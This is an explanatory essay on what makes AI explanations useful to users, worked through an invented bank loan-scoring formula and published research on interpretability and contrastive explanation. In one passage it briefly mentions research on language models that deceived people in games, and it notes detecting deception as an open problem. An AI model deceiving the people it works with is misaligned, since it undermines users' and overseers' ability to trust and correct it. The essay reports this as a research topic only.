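# What makes an explanation of an AI decision good for the user

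## What users ask when they ask why an AI gave an answer

Explainable AI is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. An explanation usually answers someone who has asked why a system gave a particular answer, such as a person who was refused a loan. The following loan refusal is invented, with numbers small enough to check by hand.

A bank scores every application with one formula:

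Score = 2 × income (in €10,000s) − 3 × missed payments in the last 24 months − 1 × debt (in €10,000s)

The bank approves a loan at a score of 4 or more. An applicant earns €40,000, missed one payment 14 months ago and owes €20,000. The score is 8 − 3 − 2 = 3, so the bank refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why. The applicant is a user in the broad sense of anyone who receives an AI's answer or is affected by it, whether or not they know any machine learning.

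The applicant may want to know how the bank got to 3. The sum above is a how-explanation, an account of the steps by which the model computed its output. An applicant who expected approval may instead want to know why the bank refused the loan rather than granting it. A useful reply is that the score fell one point short and would have been 6 without the missed payment. This is a why-explanation, an account of what made the model give this answer and not another. The applicant may also follow all the arithmetic and still object, asking why one missed payment, more than a year old, should cancel out the points from €15,000 of income. A reply to that is a justification, which gives reasons for thinking the decision correct or fair, whether or not those reasons affected the model's output.

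A correct answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. The sum does not show that 3 points is a sensible deduction. A bank could also have excellent reasons for turning down people with recent arrears but use a formula that contains a typing error.

### The system's decision and the applicant's finances

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the question "why did the system deny me credit" from the similar-sounding "why am I not credit-worthy". The formula answers the first question, which is about the system, because 3 is less than 4. The second question is about the world, namely whether the applicant would repay. If the payment failed because the applicant's employer paid wages a week late, the formula would still subtract 3 points.

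AI models often rely on proxies, which correlate with an outcome without causing it. A model can predict well this way, so an accurate explanation of its decision may reveal little about the applicant's finances. Martens and colleagues add that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble distinguishing what caused the model's decision from what causes the outcome. An applicant who hears "because of a missed payment" can easily take it as a finding about their reliability.

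A justification has to go further than an answer to either question, and researchers differ on what it should cover. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that a bank should justify refusing a loan as a court justifies a ruling. People expect a judge to give the facts of the case, the rules that apply and an argument that connects them, not the neuron firing patterns behind the ruling, and Górski thinks a refused borrower should get the same. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) holds that a justification should cover the whole model and everyone it might assess. The bank would have to show that the formula is reliable and that its use is fair and legitimate. The applicant may need both kinds of justification, because a refusal can be bad even when the bank applies its formula correctly, if the formula itself is bad.

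### A model without labelled terms

The loan formula has three terms, each with a name and a weight that someone at the bank chose. A neural network instead passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers set by training on examples. A language model is a neural network that produces text. A large one has billions of these numbers, and none is labeled as the weight on missed payments. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn. A printout of every multiplication would be a complete how-explanation, but it would not help the applicant.

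An attribution is a score for how much an input or an internal part contributed to an output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one straightforward technique, which is to change or remove one input and measure how much the output changes. For example, if removing a missed payment raises a loan score from 3 to 6, the missed payment has an attribution of −3. By the same method, income might get +8 and debt −2. In a neural network, the effect of one input often depends on the others, so some methods combine its effects across many subsets of the other inputs. Researchers use the same family of techniques to score training examples and internal components.

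Attributions can be accurate without answering the user's question. Income has the largest score of the three, so it is true that income mattered most. But it counted in the applicant's favour, so it does not explain the refusal.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a neural network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Barez and colleagues require such work to deal with the model's internals and to intervene on them to support causal claims. For example, a researcher who suspects that an internal pattern tracks late payment would suppress the pattern and check whether refusals turn into approvals.

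Researchers call such a pattern a feature if they treat it as standing for one concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes a feature more technically, as a direction in activation space. Activations are the numbers that the network's units take on while it processes an input, and a direction is a particular mixture of them, which may involve many units. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting these mixtures overlap, which makes the features hard to separate. Automated tools now extract millions of features from a single model. Much of the literature, including Zhang and colleagues, also uses "feature" for an input such as income, so "input" is the safer word for that meaning.

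*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the field's purpose as achieving concrete scientific and engineering goals, which are the goals of people who build and study models. Whether the field's results can also help a bank's customer depends on what people need from an explanation, which psychologists and philosophers studied long before neural networks were widely used.

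### What people expect from an explanation

AI systems have offered explanations for decades. Martens and colleagues cite MYCIN, a 1970s medical system with a substantial explanation component. The present user-centred view owes most to Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019), which reviewed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good. He argued that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay person.

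Four findings stand out in the review. First, explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative (the foil). Second, explanations are selective. An event may have countless causes, but people pick one or two, influenced by known biases. Third, explanations are social, because the explainer fits them to what the listener already seems to believe. Fourth, causes matter more than probabilities. Even if the bank truthfully told the applicant that most people with a score of 3 fall behind on their repayments, the applicant would still want to know why those people fall behind.

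Based on these findings, 8 − 3 − 2 = 3 only gives the user material for an explanation. Miller calls extracting and displaying a chain of causes "causal attribution", and it leaves the user to build the explanation. An expert may be able to do this, but Miller thinks it is unreasonable to expect it of a lay user for most AI models, however good the display.

According to the review, people tend to ask about what surprises them, and they want a stable mental model of how something works so that they can predict and control it. The applicant will rely on that model when deciding whether to apply again. Miller allows that an explainer who wants to win trust could do better with a less likely but more convincing account than with the true cause. A bank has an obvious interest in winning trust, which matters when judging its explanations.

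Miller also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two senses of "why": "how come" and "what for". Ball bearings are round because someone wanted them round, while planets are round for no purpose. The 3 points for a missed payment are like the ball bearing, because someone at the bank chose the number and can give a reason for it. A single number inside a trained network is probably closer to the planet, because training produced it and no one can say what they meant by it. A user who wants the designer's reason therefore has to ask the people who chose the data, the training goal and the use of the model.

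Few researchers have since tested their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that suggested tests with people, and 128 of those contained such a test, or 0.7% of the total. A search of titles and abstracts will miss some studies, but Suh and colleagues calculate that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Eleven of the 253 papers cited a 2017 survey by Miller and others that found no empirical testing in any of 23 workshop papers, yet five of those eleven had no human evaluation either.

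### When the reply fits a different question

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, show what can happen when people receive a correct explanation that does not answer their question. They interviewed nine people who had once applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. Each looked at an AI's score of 31 for a person who wanted a higher credit limit. The researchers then showed three explanations, one at a time:

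- a list of attributions
- a counterfactual explanation, which is a statement of what change in the input would have changed the decision
- a set of curves showing how the score would move if one input varied.

After each explanation, participants answered four questions: which inputs had mattered most, whether a given value had helped or hurt, whether raising it would raise the score, and what the person could change to reach 50. No single explanation could answer all four, but the participants rarely noticed. They read correctly what an explanation did contain and filled in the rest from their own assumptions about how it worked. Four of the nine thought the attributions showed which way an input should move. One reasoned that inputs with negative contributions must be too low and should be raised. In the invented loan, debt has an attribution of −2, so the same reasoning would lead the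 applicant to borrow more.

Nine interviews are too few to show how common these mistakes are, but they support a more general argument in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (Vlases and Morrison, 2026). Different explanation techniques answer different questions, people express their doubts in ordinary language, and nobody can assume that a user knows which technique fits which doubt. Vlases and Morrison conclude that the system should match the technique to the doubt. They argue from logic and leave testing to later studies.

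The interviews suggest that matching explanations to users' questions is not enough to correct a mistake a user has already made. Xuan and colleagues also gave participants all three explanations together, and then a chatbot that picked a suitable explanation for each question. Many participants kept their earlier misreading, and some took the new material as confirmation. The researchers then built a version that first told users why the current explanation could not support their conclusion, and then gave them another. In an online study with 316 people, this version made users significantly better at recognising what they could not learn from an explanation. A bank that sends the applicant a list of attributions should therefore state what the list does not show, including which changes would help.

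### Who is asking

Different people ask different questions about the same refusal. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) groups people by what they know and what they are trying to do.

A developer knows the model well but lending less well, and wants to find faults, such as the program wrongly counting a payment missed 25 months ago. This calls for a detailed how-explanation, and Dhar and colleagues consider the main mechanistic methods best suited to developers. An auditor has some knowledge of both fields and needs to look beyond one applicant's calculation. The auditor wants to know whether the deduction for missed payments falls harder on some groups of applicants, and whether the bank complied with the rules that apply to it.

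A loan officer who relies on the score knows lending but usually not machine learning, and has to decide today whether to follow the score. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who give such professionals a ranked list of influential inputs and believe this explains the prediction. But the professionals want to know how the prediction would change if someone took a feasible step, and whether they can trust the data in all conditions.

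A loan applicant often knows little about lending or models, and wants to understand the refusal, contest it or decide whether to trust it. Dhar and colleagues find that counterfactual explanations suit such applicants better than mechanistic methods. One person can have several roles, as when a developer also audits the model.

A single explanation will seldom suit everyone. Martens and colleagues warn that the detail a developer needs may overwhelm the applicant, while a version simple enough for the applicant may not satisfy a regulator. The applicant's interests can also conflict with the bank's, because telling the applicant exactly what income would have been enough reveals a threshold that the bank may regard as a trade secret.

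Even among people without technical training, the questions vary. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people, including job counsellors, job-seekers, care workers and retired people, to decide whether an institution should adopt an AI system. Some considered a system that predicts job-seekers' chances of employment, and others a health wristband for elderly care. They could ask any questions they liked before deciding. Those who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it operated. Technical questions were the largest group, at 187, but many of them came up only after the researchers handed out a prepared list of questions.

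The participants were judging a system in advance and had no decision against them to dispute, so an applicant who has been refused may ask different questions. An applicant who sees the score as a threat may still first want to know why the bank uses one, which the calculation does not explain.

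## Choosing between how the answer was computed and why it was chosen

Whoever replies to the refused applicant has to decide which question to answer. "You missed a payment" could describe a step in the calculation, identify the fact that decided the outcome, or offer a justification for the refusal. Changing one fact about the case and checking whether the answer still holds can help tell these apart.

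Suppose the bank calculates every score in advance and stores them in a table. The program looks up the applicant's row, finds a 3 and refuses the loan. It does no subtraction, so the how-explanation 8 − 3 − 2 = 3 is no longer true. The why-explanation still is, because the row for the same applicant without the missed payment contains a 6.

Now suppose the bank keeps its formula but discovers that a payment missed more than a year ago does not predict whether someone will repay. The how-explanation and the why-explanation are still correct, but the bank has lost its justification.

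A how-explanation is true if the model took the steps it lists. A why-explanation is true if changing the factor it names would have changed the answer. A justification succeeds if its reasons support the decision. Whether they do depends on facts about lending and on the bank's obligations to its customers.

### Mechanism and purpose

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability set strict conditions for explaining how a model computed its answer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the study of model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations of neural networks.

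A model-level explanation covers only the neural network. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The product people use is a larger system, which picks a token and may also run searches, use other tools or combine several models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining the model may not explain what the system does. In the invented loan example, the formula is the model, and the online form that collects the applicant's income is part of the larger system.

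An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the model. Its opposite is a simplification that helps people predict the model but doesn't correspond to anything inside it. For example, "The bank's computer is wary of late payers" would help an applicant guess what will happen, but an ontic explanation would cite the weight of −3 in the bank's formula.

A causal-mechanistic explanation shows how each step from input to output affects the next. A correlation is not enough. Even if most refused applicants lived in rented flats, that would not explain any refusal, because the formula has no term for housing.

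An explanation is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong. Someone who thinks the formula deducts 3 points for a missed payment can resubmit the application without the missed payment. If the new score isn't 6, they are wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this kind of explanation with a telic one, which explains something by its purpose, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood. A telic explanation of the 3 points is that the bank deducts them to avoid lending to people who will not repay. The applicant may find this more helpful than the sum, but it leaves out how the deduction changes the score. It also doesn't justify the deduction, because a rule can have a sensible purpose and fail to achieve it. A single weight in a trained network has no such purpose.

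Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that even an explanation that meets all four conditions has to suit its user. Someone who must guarantee a system's behaviour needs more precision than someone who wants to adjust it roughly.

### Several true accounts of one refusal

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to study anything that processes information. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives a clear statement of them, which fits the loan as follows:

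- At the computational level, the question is what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The bank's system has to separate people who will repay from people who will not.
- At the algorithmic level, the question is which steps and representations the system uses. It multiplies three inputs by their weights, adds the results and compares the total with 4.
- At the implementation level, the question is how a physical device carries out those steps. A processor in the bank's data centre switches electrical signals.

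All of these accounts are true of the same refusal, but an account at one level does not establish an account at another. For example, the formula and the table of stored scores solve the same problem by different steps, and nobody could tell from the decisions alone which one produced them.

*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) reports that, in a debate among psychologists and linguists about language models, several commentators stressed that a model can match human behaviour at the computational level without processing sentences the way people do. Similarly, if a bank's AI agrees with its best loan officer in every case, that does not show that the AI weighs an applicant's circumstances as the officer does.

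A description can also be useful at one level and wrong at another. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* argues that rules and symbols can describe what problem a mind solves, even if the mind works more like a neural network underneath. By the same reasoning, a bank may summarise a neural network's lending decisions as a short list of rules, as long as it does not present the rules as the steps the network took.

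For neural networks, the implementation level is the best understood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it as matrix multiplication on specialised chips, and think researchers know essentially everything about it in formal terms. Researchers mostly don't know what algorithm the network runs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that explainable AI is still far from accounting for everything these models do.

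Researchers place their own methods at different levels of Marr's scale. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) holds that mechanistic interpretability does best at the implementation level, while experiments with prompts (the text given to a model) reveal more at the computational level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want mechanistic explanations at the algorithmic and computational levels. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, see no need for a single correct level. A network may contain mechanisms within mechanisms, and which ones matter depends on the goal, such as controlling the output or detecting deception. They also class mechanistic interpretability as explanation for theorists rather than for non-specialists.

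### Explaining a decision by reasons

A person who has to judge a decision may not need to know how the algorithm works. Zerilli (2020), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons is often enough, as long as it matches what the system does.

The argument builds on Daniel Dennett's account of three ways to predict a thing's behaviour. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, the design stance uses knowledge of how the thing's parts work, and the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. To predict a chess computer's next move, for example, someone could trace its electrical currents or read millions of lines of code. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then rank the 20 or 30 legal moves. The computer will probably play one of the best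 four.

Zerilli starts from how people explain their own decisions. When a council bans tall buildings, it explains that it wants to protect the area's recreational facilities and believes the ban is necessary to do so. Nobody examines the councillors' brains to explain the decision. Courts, public offices and companies also give their reasons by stating what they believe and want.

Zerilli thinks that when a machine takes over a decision from a person, its explanation should normally meet the same standard as the person's. Both human brains and neural networks are hard to understand because so many processes act at once that no short description of their workings is available. It would make little sense to require a full account of how one works but not the other.

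Zerilli also defends reason-based explanations on their own merits, since a critic could reply that people accept reasons from each other only because they cannot get anything better. These explanations are short enough for the person affected to understand. They also support predictions, which people can use to check whether the stated reasons really led to the decision. If they did, those reasons should predict the same outcome when the same events happen again.

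Prediction alone would not be enough, because someone could run a perfect simulation of a system without understanding why it does anything. Zerilli's standard for accuracy is that a machine's reasons should predict its behaviour at least as well as people's reasons predict theirs. Zerilli concedes that it may be impossible to measure how well people's reasons predict their behaviour, so the standard is hard to apply.

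Zerilli illustrates what a network's "beliefs" might be with a network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Some of its beliefs are the facts that staff enter about a prisoner. The others are generalisations from its training, such as that good behaviour means low risk, or that an offence above 8 on a ten-point scale by someone over 21 means high risk. Given these rules, anyone can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scores 7 will be rated low risk.

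Real systems can be almost as predictable. Zerilli cites a risk tool that used 137 variables, but researchers could predict its ratings from a person's age and number of previous convictions.

The best-known example in the paper is an image classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the classifier had learned to identify wolves by the snow. Its reason for classifying an animal as a wolf was that there was snow in the picture. Anyone who knows about animals can see that this is a bad reason, even if they know nothing about neural networks.

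A bank could explain its refusal in the same style: "The system treats a missed payment as a strong sign that someone will not repay, and counts it as heavily as €15,000 of income." This is a why-explanation, and the applicant could use it to predict other decisions or to object to the rule. Zerilli states that it does not justify the refusal. It gives someone who already knows about lending enough information to judge whether the refusal was justified.

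### When reasons are not enough

Zerilli describes several cases that call for a deeper explanation. In one, the stated reasons do not predict the system's behaviour. This can happen when many inputs contribute equally, because a short list of reasons would predict badly and a complete list would be too long to help.

Very simple systems are another case, since Zerilli suggests that the simpler the system, the more detail people should expect. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes Dennett's related condition that talk of beliefs is appropriate only if it explains a thing better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. This is how Dennett avoids attributing beliefs to thermometers. The loan formula also fails this test, because the sum predicts every score exactly. A bank with such a simple formula has no good excuse for telling people what "the system believes" instead of giving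 them the formula.

People may also know a system's reason but be unable to judge it. Zerilli mentions a model that linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia. The link arose because hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively, which improved their chances, not because asthma protects against pneumonia. A doctor who heard only that asthma lowers the risk could wrongly send such a patient home. Nobody knows what explains some correlations, and in those cases even a detailed account of the model will not show whether to trust its advice.

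Finally, engineers who have to repair or improve a system need to know how its parts work.

Zerilli's treatment of proxies is less convincing. Suppose a risk tool uses age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data, and an explanation gives race as the reason for a high score. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. But it could harm a prisoner's appeal. A prisoner who argued that the tool had used race would lose the point as soon as the developer showed that race was not an input. The prisoner might never make the stronger complaint that the tool's inputs stand in for race. Users need to know whether the model used the stated reason or whether that reason only correlates with something the model used.

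Another, more basic objection is that AI systems may not fit human categories at all. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) finds good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, but reports that philosophers still debate whether such descriptions are literally justified or only a useful way of talking. Zerilli does not need to settle this debate, because the argument requires only that something in the system plays the role that a belief plays in explaining a person.

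The practical side of the objection is harder to answer. Zerilli proposes attributing to a network the beliefs that would make sense for a person doing the same job. But a person sorting wolves from huskies would look at the animals, and anyone who assumed the classifier did the same would have wrongly expected it to recognise a husky in the snow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. The explainer therefore has to test a system to find its reasons, and some of those reasons may be hard to put into words.

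Zerilli considers only supervised systems, which learn from examples that people have labelled, and assumes they are too simple to deceive anyone. That premise has also dated. It may still be reasonable for a credit-scoring model, but it would not be for a language model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite research on models that deceived people in games, and Williams and colleagues list detecting deception as one of the field's open problems.

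### What a result means to the person who receives it

Psychology offers a different reason for not simply describing the computation. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes an "explanation", which describes how a system produced a result, from an "interpretation", which conveys what the result means to the user.

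A car's "check engine" light may come on because the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, but to the driver it means the car needs to go to a mechanic. Similarly, a rejected rental applicant could receive the model's equation, with their details filled in and a result below the threshold. It would be more useful to hear that their lack of a rental history made them look like a risk, since they could then start building one.

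The distinction rests on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people remember and use information. According to the theory, people form an exact record of what they see and, at the same time, a separate impression of its essential meaning, called the gist. When making a decision, people, especially experts in their own field, prefer to use the least precise version that still meaningfully distinguishes their options.

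People do not derive the gist from the exact record, so more precise figures will not necessarily help them understand. An applicant may remember a score of 3 without knowing whether 3 is hopeless or nearly enough. "You fell just short, and the missed payment made the difference" conveys what the number means.

Broniatowski cites an experiment in which people could inspect how a model with only a few inputs worked. This did not improve their predictions, and it may have made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes by giving them too much information. But much of the evidence for the theory comes from research on medical decisions, numbers and stories, and Broniatowski describes the data that directly support the distinction between explanation and interpretation as preliminary. People also differ, and someone who is good with numbers or enjoys working things out may prefer the equation.

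One of Broniatowski's examples shows a risk in conveying meaning. A system estimates that a patient with a sore throat has a 5% to 10% chance of a bacterial infection and advises against antibiotics. The suggested interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm others by promoting resistance. These are good reasons for the advice, but the model calculated only the chance of infection. A patient could easily think it had also weighed their own risk of side effects. It would be safer to give the system's estimate first, then say the other reasons come from medical knowledge.

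Broniatowski also uses "why" in the sense of "what for", and describes a lending system as a ladder. The system's purpose, recommending loans, is at the top, and below it are the credit score, the neural network, the computation and the hardware, in that order. Asking "how" leads down the ladder and asking "why" leads up. On this ladder, the system calculates a score because the bank wants to decide whom to lend to. That answer would not help an applicant who wants to know what led to the refusal.

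### When someone has to understand the whole system

Most of the arguments so far favour telling users less about the computation. The main argument on the other side is safety. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that explanations of single decisions cannot show how a system will behave in untested situations. Predicting that requires someone to understand how the system's parts work together.

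For example, a refusal letter about one missed payment would not reveal that the loan formula approves a debt-free applicant who earns €200,000 and has missed ten payments, with a score of 40 − 30 − 0 = 10. Anyone who can see the whole formula can find this case in a minute.

Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. Researchers found that if they stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this weakness, which could be dangerous in a system that scans luggage for weapons. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture would not have explained the mistake, because it would not show why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. The researchers then found neurons inside CLIP that responded both to pictures of things and to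 written words. This let them explain the mistake and predict similar ones.

Kästner and Crook recommend seeking such knowledge with the methods that biologists use on organisms. Researchers divide a system's behaviour into smaller functions, find the parts that perform them, and try to rebuild the mechanism. Chris Olah and colleagues did this with part of an image classifier called InceptionV1. They found a group of neurons, spread over five layers, that detects curves. It involves about 50,000 parameters (the numbers set by training), but can be described in a few sentences. Simple filters combine into lines, and lines combine into curves. The researchers then built a copy by setting its parameters by hand, and it responded to test images much as the original did.

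This is good evidence for one mechanism, but it does not show that we understand the whole system. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, points out that InceptionV1 has 22 layers, and that explaining small, local mechanisms may be the best available result, as in neuroscience. Kästner and Crook respond to worries about scale by arguing that the same patterns recur within a network, that researchers need not describe every parameter, and that findings about one model may apply to others.

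Kästner and Crook regard other methods as complementary, and accept that understanding the whole system takes a lot of resources and is not always necessary. An applicant who wants to understand one refusal does not need that understanding, but may still benefit if someone else has it. Kästner and Crook note that lay people often trust a technology because they believe somebody understands it deeply.

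Rabiza gives a more philosophical defense of mechanistic explanation. Scientists in biology and neuroscience often explain why something happens by showing how its parts produce it, and Rabiza sees no reason in principle why this should not work for AI. Rabiza argues that researchers can describe a neural network's functional parts and leave out the hardware, in what philosophers call a mechanism sketch. This answers the objection that a mechanism needs physical parts, whereas a neural network is usually mathematics that a computer simulates. The hardware matters only in special cases, such as when a slow processor delays image recognition in a self-driving car.

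Rabiza also hopes that mechanistic research can produce detailed explanations for developers and simplified ones for everyone else, but concedes that revealing a system's inner workings may not help lay people make sense of its outputs. Some internal patterns match no familiar concept, and understanding an explanation of them often takes technical training. Rabiza calls for more studies with the people who would receive such explanations. Until those studies exist, explaining why a system chose an answer by describing how it computed the answer is a strategy for specialists.

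### Whether a model has causes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Kästner and Crook, and Rabiza all describe AI models in terms of causes. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, thinks this is, strictly speaking, a mistake, because a model is an abstract mathematical object, like a function, and mathematical objects don't cause anything. Causes exist only in the computer that runs the model. An explanation of the model itself shows counterfactual dependence, meaning how the output would differ if the input, internal parameters or training data were different.

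Anyone who holds this view has to explain why explanations run only from input to output. Someone who knows that the applicant has a score of 3, an income of €40,000 and a debt of €20,000 can work out that there was one missed payment, but the score does not explain the missed payment. Buijsman answers that a program has to carry out its instructions in a certain order, with the input before the output, so changing the input can change the output but not the other way round.

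Someone writing to a loan applicant can usually ignore this dispute, because both sides would agree that the score would have been 6 without the missed payment. The dispute matters when the computer does not do what the model specifies. Suppose a fault makes the bank's computer read €40,000 as €4,000. Without the missed payment, the formula gives 6 and an approval, but the faulty computer gives 0.8 − 0 − 2 = −1.2 and a refusal. The usual why-explanation would then be false of what happened to the applicant, even though it is true of the formula. Before a bank uses its formula to explain a decision, it should check that the formula produced that decision.

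Buijsman's approach also covers questions about a model's general behaviour. Some face recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin because most of the faces in their training data had light skin. More representative data reduced the gap considerably. An account of how a system processed one face would not have shown the gap or its cause.

Other answers come from mathematics. Buijsman cites a theorem that no model can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once, except in special cases. If an auditor asks why a lending model is fair by one measure and unfair by another, the theorem may be a better answer than any detail of how the model works.

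### How to choose

The choice depends on what the user wants to do with the answer.

| What the user wants to do | What to give | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fault, improve the system or check its safety in new situations | A how-explanation | A why-explanation of one decision can leave other faults hidden. A justification of the lending policy will not reveal that the computer misreads incomes. |
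| Predict the system's answers or decide what to change | A why-explanation | A full account of the computation can bury the factor that mattered. A justification may give good reasons that played no part in the decision. |
| Judge whether the decision was right, or defend it to others | A why-explanation and a justification | Correct arithmetic can make a bad rule look fair. A justification alone does not show whether the model followed the reasons it gives. |

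The wolf classifier illustrates the first row. A developer who learns that it relied on snow knows about one fault, but as Broniatowski points out, this does not show whether the classifier would be accurate on pictures without snow. The developer has to investigate further, while a user who only wants to judge that one answer does not need to.

Giving a justification instead of a why-explanation is perhaps the easiest mistake for a bank to make, because it can send everyone the same general letter about responsible lending. Suppose another applicant earns €40,000, has missed no payments and owes €50,000. The score is 8 − 0 − 5 = 3, and the bank refuses this loan as well. If the bank's standard letter explains at length why it takes missed payments seriously, every sentence may be true, but the applicant will not learn that the debt was the problem.

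If the bank cannot ask what an applicant wants to do, it can reasonably start with a why-explanation, which the applicant needs both to reapply and to object. The bank should then give its reasons for the rule separately, labelled as such, so that the applicant does not mistake them for steps in the calculation. It should provide the full calculation on request, though a formula of three terms is short enough to print in the letter.

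## Finding the alternative the user has in mind

To explain a refusal usefully, the bank has to know the applicant's foil, the alternative they are comparing the refusal with. People often don't state it, so two applicants can ask for an explanation in the same words and need different answers.

### How the foil changes the answer

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A farmer may explain it by the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization may explain it by the government's failure to store enough food. Both can be right, because they have different comparisons in mind. The farmer asks why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, when there was no drought. The official asks why it happened in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought.

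Under Lipton's difference condition, explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Suppose Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones did not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains this if Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had untreated syphilis too, syphilis is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but something else must explain why only Smith developed it.

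The loan applicant might be thinking of either of two approvals. A colleague who earns €35,000, has missed no payments and owes €20,000 recently got a loan from the same bank. The bank also approved the applicant a year ago, when they had the same income and missed payment but owed only €10,000.

| Case | Income | Missed payments | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant now | 8 | −3 | −2 | 3 | Refusal |
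| The colleague | 7 | 0 | −2 | 5 | Approval |
| The applicant a year ago | 8 | −3 | −1 | 4 | Approval |

The applicant has the same debt as the colleague and a higher income, so only the missed payment can explain why the bank treated them differently. The applicant's income and missed payment have not changed since last year, so the extra €10,000 of debt explains why the decision changed. Income is the largest term in every row, but it explains neither difference.

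A true answer to one of these questions can sound like an excuse to someone asking the other. If the bank blames the missed payment, an applicant who is comparing this decision with last year's can reply that the bank was willing to lend then, when the missed payment was only two months old.

### Why a comparison makes the question easier

According to Lipton, asking why something happened often amounts to asking what would have been different beforehand if it had not happened. Without a comparison, that question has too many answers. The applicant's score would have been at least 4 with €10,000 less debt, €5,000 more income or no missed payment. A comparison with another case narrows the question by holding fixed whatever the two cases share, even if the applicant does not know all of it.

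The same reasoning counts against replying with a complete list of causes. Lipton imagines a car owner who receives a full scientific explanation of why the car is belching black smoke. Many of the causes listed also keep the engine running, so removing one of those might only stop the car. Knowing why the car is smoking rather than running normally would help the owner more.

The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a looser rule, under which the explainer cites a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lipton objects that this rule allows too many explanations, as the loan example shows. The applicant's debt contributed to the bank's decision to refuse the applicant, but could not have contributed to a decision to refuse the colleague. By Lewis's rule, the debt would explain why the bank refused only the applicant, even though both people owe the same amount.

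Lipton does not say what to do when two cases differ in several ways, as real cases nearly always do. If the bank uses a scoring formula, it can subtract one case's score from the other's term by term. Compared with the colleague, the applicant loses 3 points for the missed payment and gains 1 for income, and so scores 2 points lower. A friend who earns €45,000, has missed no payments and owes €20,000 scores 7. The applicant differs from this friend in two ways, both of which lower the applicant's score. The bank would have approved the loan if either difference had been absent, so it should mention both.

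*Why this and not that?* (2025), which draws partly on Lipton, treats such comparisons in formal logic. Its method explains why a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) gives different results for two similar cases, separating what the cases share from what sets them apart.

### How people guess an unstated foil

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, use this story to introduce two experiments on how people and language models work out which alternative a questioner has in mind.

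In the first experiment, 200 people in the United States read 15 short scenes. In one, Sally opens a window. About a quarter of participants saw the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the questioner meant from three options, such as why she did not turn on the air conditioning instead. The other three groups never saw the question. One group said what they thought could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another picked the event closest to what she did, and the last said what could have happened instead.

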